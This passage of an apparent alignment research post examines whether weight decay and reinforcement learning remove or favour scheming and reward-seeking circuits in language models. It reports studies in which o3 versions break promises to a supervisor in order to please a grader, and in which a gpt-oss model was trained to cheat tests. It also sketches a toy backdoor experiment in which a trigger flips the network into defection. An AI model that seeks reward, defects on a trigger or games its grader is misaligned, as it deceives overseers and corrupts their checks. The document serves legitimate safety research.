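Weight decay acts mainly during pretraining, which is probably too early to remove scheming. Hubinger guesses that pretraining alone will not make language models deceptive, because predicting text is a simple objective. He sees more risk once developers fine-tune a model toward something complicated, such as human approval. If circuits for scheming formed during reinforcement learning, weight decay would have almost stopped acting by then.

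Weight decay can suppress a circuit's behavior before it removes the circuit. Suppose that, on a triggering input, a dormant circuit gives a harmful action a logit of 20, and the rest of the model gives the normal action a logit of 10. If the circuit's output is a product of two weights, the harmful action's logit falls to 10 after half of the weights' half-life. After that, the normal action has the higher logit. Someone who tested the model then might conclude that the circuit was gone, although a little fine-tuning could bring the behavior back.

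Partial removal is less reassuring when a model acts many times. Suppose decay has continued until the harmful action's logit is 10 below the normal action's. The model then chooses the harmful action with a probability of about 0.000045, or about 45 times over a million triggering inputs.

### Whether general solutions favor reward-seeking

If training replaces special-purpose circuits with general ones, it might strengthen an unwanted strategy that happens to be general. A model could learn a separate habit for each training task, or it could learn one strategy for all of them, which is to work out which answers the grader (the process that scores its answers during training) will score highly and give those.

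The circuit efficiency argument applies here too. Suppose each of E tasks needs its own habit with a squared norm of h, while a strategy that covers all of them has a squared norm of R. The general strategy has a smaller squared norm than the habits combined once E exceeds R/h, just as the Fourier circuit has a smaller one than memorization once there are enough sums to memorize. But doing what the user intends is also a general strategy. It gives the same answers as following the grader whenever the grader judges correctly, and when the grader makes a mistake, following the grader earns more reward.

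#### Measuring reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

To change those beliefs, the team fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite claims. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The team didn't put the claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. It then compared how the two copies behaved.

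In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the difference between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

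A similar trend appeared in 14 coding evaluations, where the documents described preferences about harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use. As training progressed, the model increasingly followed the grader when the grader disagreed with users or developers, but its choices between parties other than the grader changed little. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

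As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises. The team suspects that simply reading about honesty made the model more honest. Comparing the copies largely corrects for this, since both read about honesty.

These experiments do not measure scheming directly, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both seeking reward for its own sake and seeking it to protect another goal. They also treat reward-seeking as specific to particular kinds of input, so a model may reason about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

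*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) made a first attempt to repeat the finding on another model and did not find the effect. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. This type of reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce the effect, but one negative result on a different model does not refute the trend in o3.

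#### How varied training could select a general strategy

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to offer a hypothesis about when reward-seeking should emerge. In the model, more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety can make up for a low starting probability. The boundary between where reward-seeking emerges and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line when variety and starting probability are plotted on logarithmic scales.

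A simple calculation gives a boundary of that shape. Suppose a model trains equally on E environments. In each one it can succeed through a habit that works only there, with probability s, or through a strategy that works everywhere, with probability g. Training adjusts a separate score for each habit and one shared score for the strategy. While both are rare, basic reinforcement learning changes their probabilities as follows:

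rate of change of g ≈ g²

rate of change of s ≈ s² / E

Each habit grows more slowly because it benefits from only one environment. From starting values g₀ and s₀, the general strategy takes off after a time of about 1/g₀ and the habits after about E/s₀. The general strategy therefore wins if

E > s₀ / g₀

If each habit starts with a probability of 1% and the general strategy with 0.001%, the boundary lies at 1,000 environments.

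Because of the squares, whatever starts out more common also grows faster. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines these "rich-get-richer" dynamics and how a model's properties before reinforcement learning influence the result. Variety favors general strategies, and starting probabilities determine which one wins among those that score equally well. In the calculation above, an honest general strategy would beat reward-seeking if it started with a higher probability and earned the same reward.

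Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, treats the problem more formally. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. It is meant to help researchers quantitatively compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The team tested it on several models and training set-ups.

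This selection comes from the reward, so it doesn't require weight decay. Højmark and colleagues also explain that further training may not undo it, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader gets high reward and training has nothing to penalize. If the model misbehaves and developers train against the misbehavior, they may only correct the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards in that situation.

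### A toy experiment

An experimenter could test every premise except the first on a small network that does no planning. The input would be two numbers, a and b, and two letters, each drawn from a set of four. If the letters match, the right answer is a + b modulo 53, and if they differ, it is a − b modulo 53. The letters stand in for the signs a schemer would use to tell whether it is in training or deployment, and subtraction stands in for defection.

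There are 2,809 pairs of numbers and 16 pairs of letters, or 44,944 inputs. The network would first train on all of them until it got every answer right. The experimenter would then copy it and continue training the copies on only the 11,236 inputs with matching letters. Every number and letter would still appear, so the embeddings would keep receiving gradients. But comparing the letters would no longer be necessary, because a network that always added would do equally well.

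To test whether separate weights matter, some networks could learn a different rule instead of subtraction, such as replacing the first number according to a fixed random list. Subtraction can reuse the sine and cosine waves that the network computes for addition, while memorizing the list takes more separate weights. If sharing weights protects a circuit from weight decay, subtraction should last longer than the memorized list.

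If a solution with a lower parameter norm exists, new networks trained only on matching letters should reach a lower norm than the original network at the same training loss. If the copies eventually reached a similar norm and stopped comparing the letters, they would have reached that solution through training too. Norms vary between random starts, so each condition would need many networks.

The copies could train for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, with weight decay set to 0, 0.1 or 1. Any loss of subtraction at zero decay would have to come from the gradient overwriting its weights. Another group could train on inputs with different letters once every 1,000 steps, to test whether occasional use is enough to preserve the rule.

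Testing an unused circuit would require a small addition to the experiment. In the first stage, the network could also be trained to indicate, through a second output, whether a is larger than b. In the second stage, the experimenter would stop counting errors on that output toward the training loss and measure how quickly it became unreliable.

To check whether removal was complete, the experimenter would retrain each copy on just 100 inputs with different letters and test it on the rest. A copy that still had most of the subtraction circuit should recover the whole table. The new networks trained only on addition would go through the same retraining, since their addition training might help some of them learn subtraction quickly. A copy would count as having lost the circuit only if it did no better than these networks on the test.
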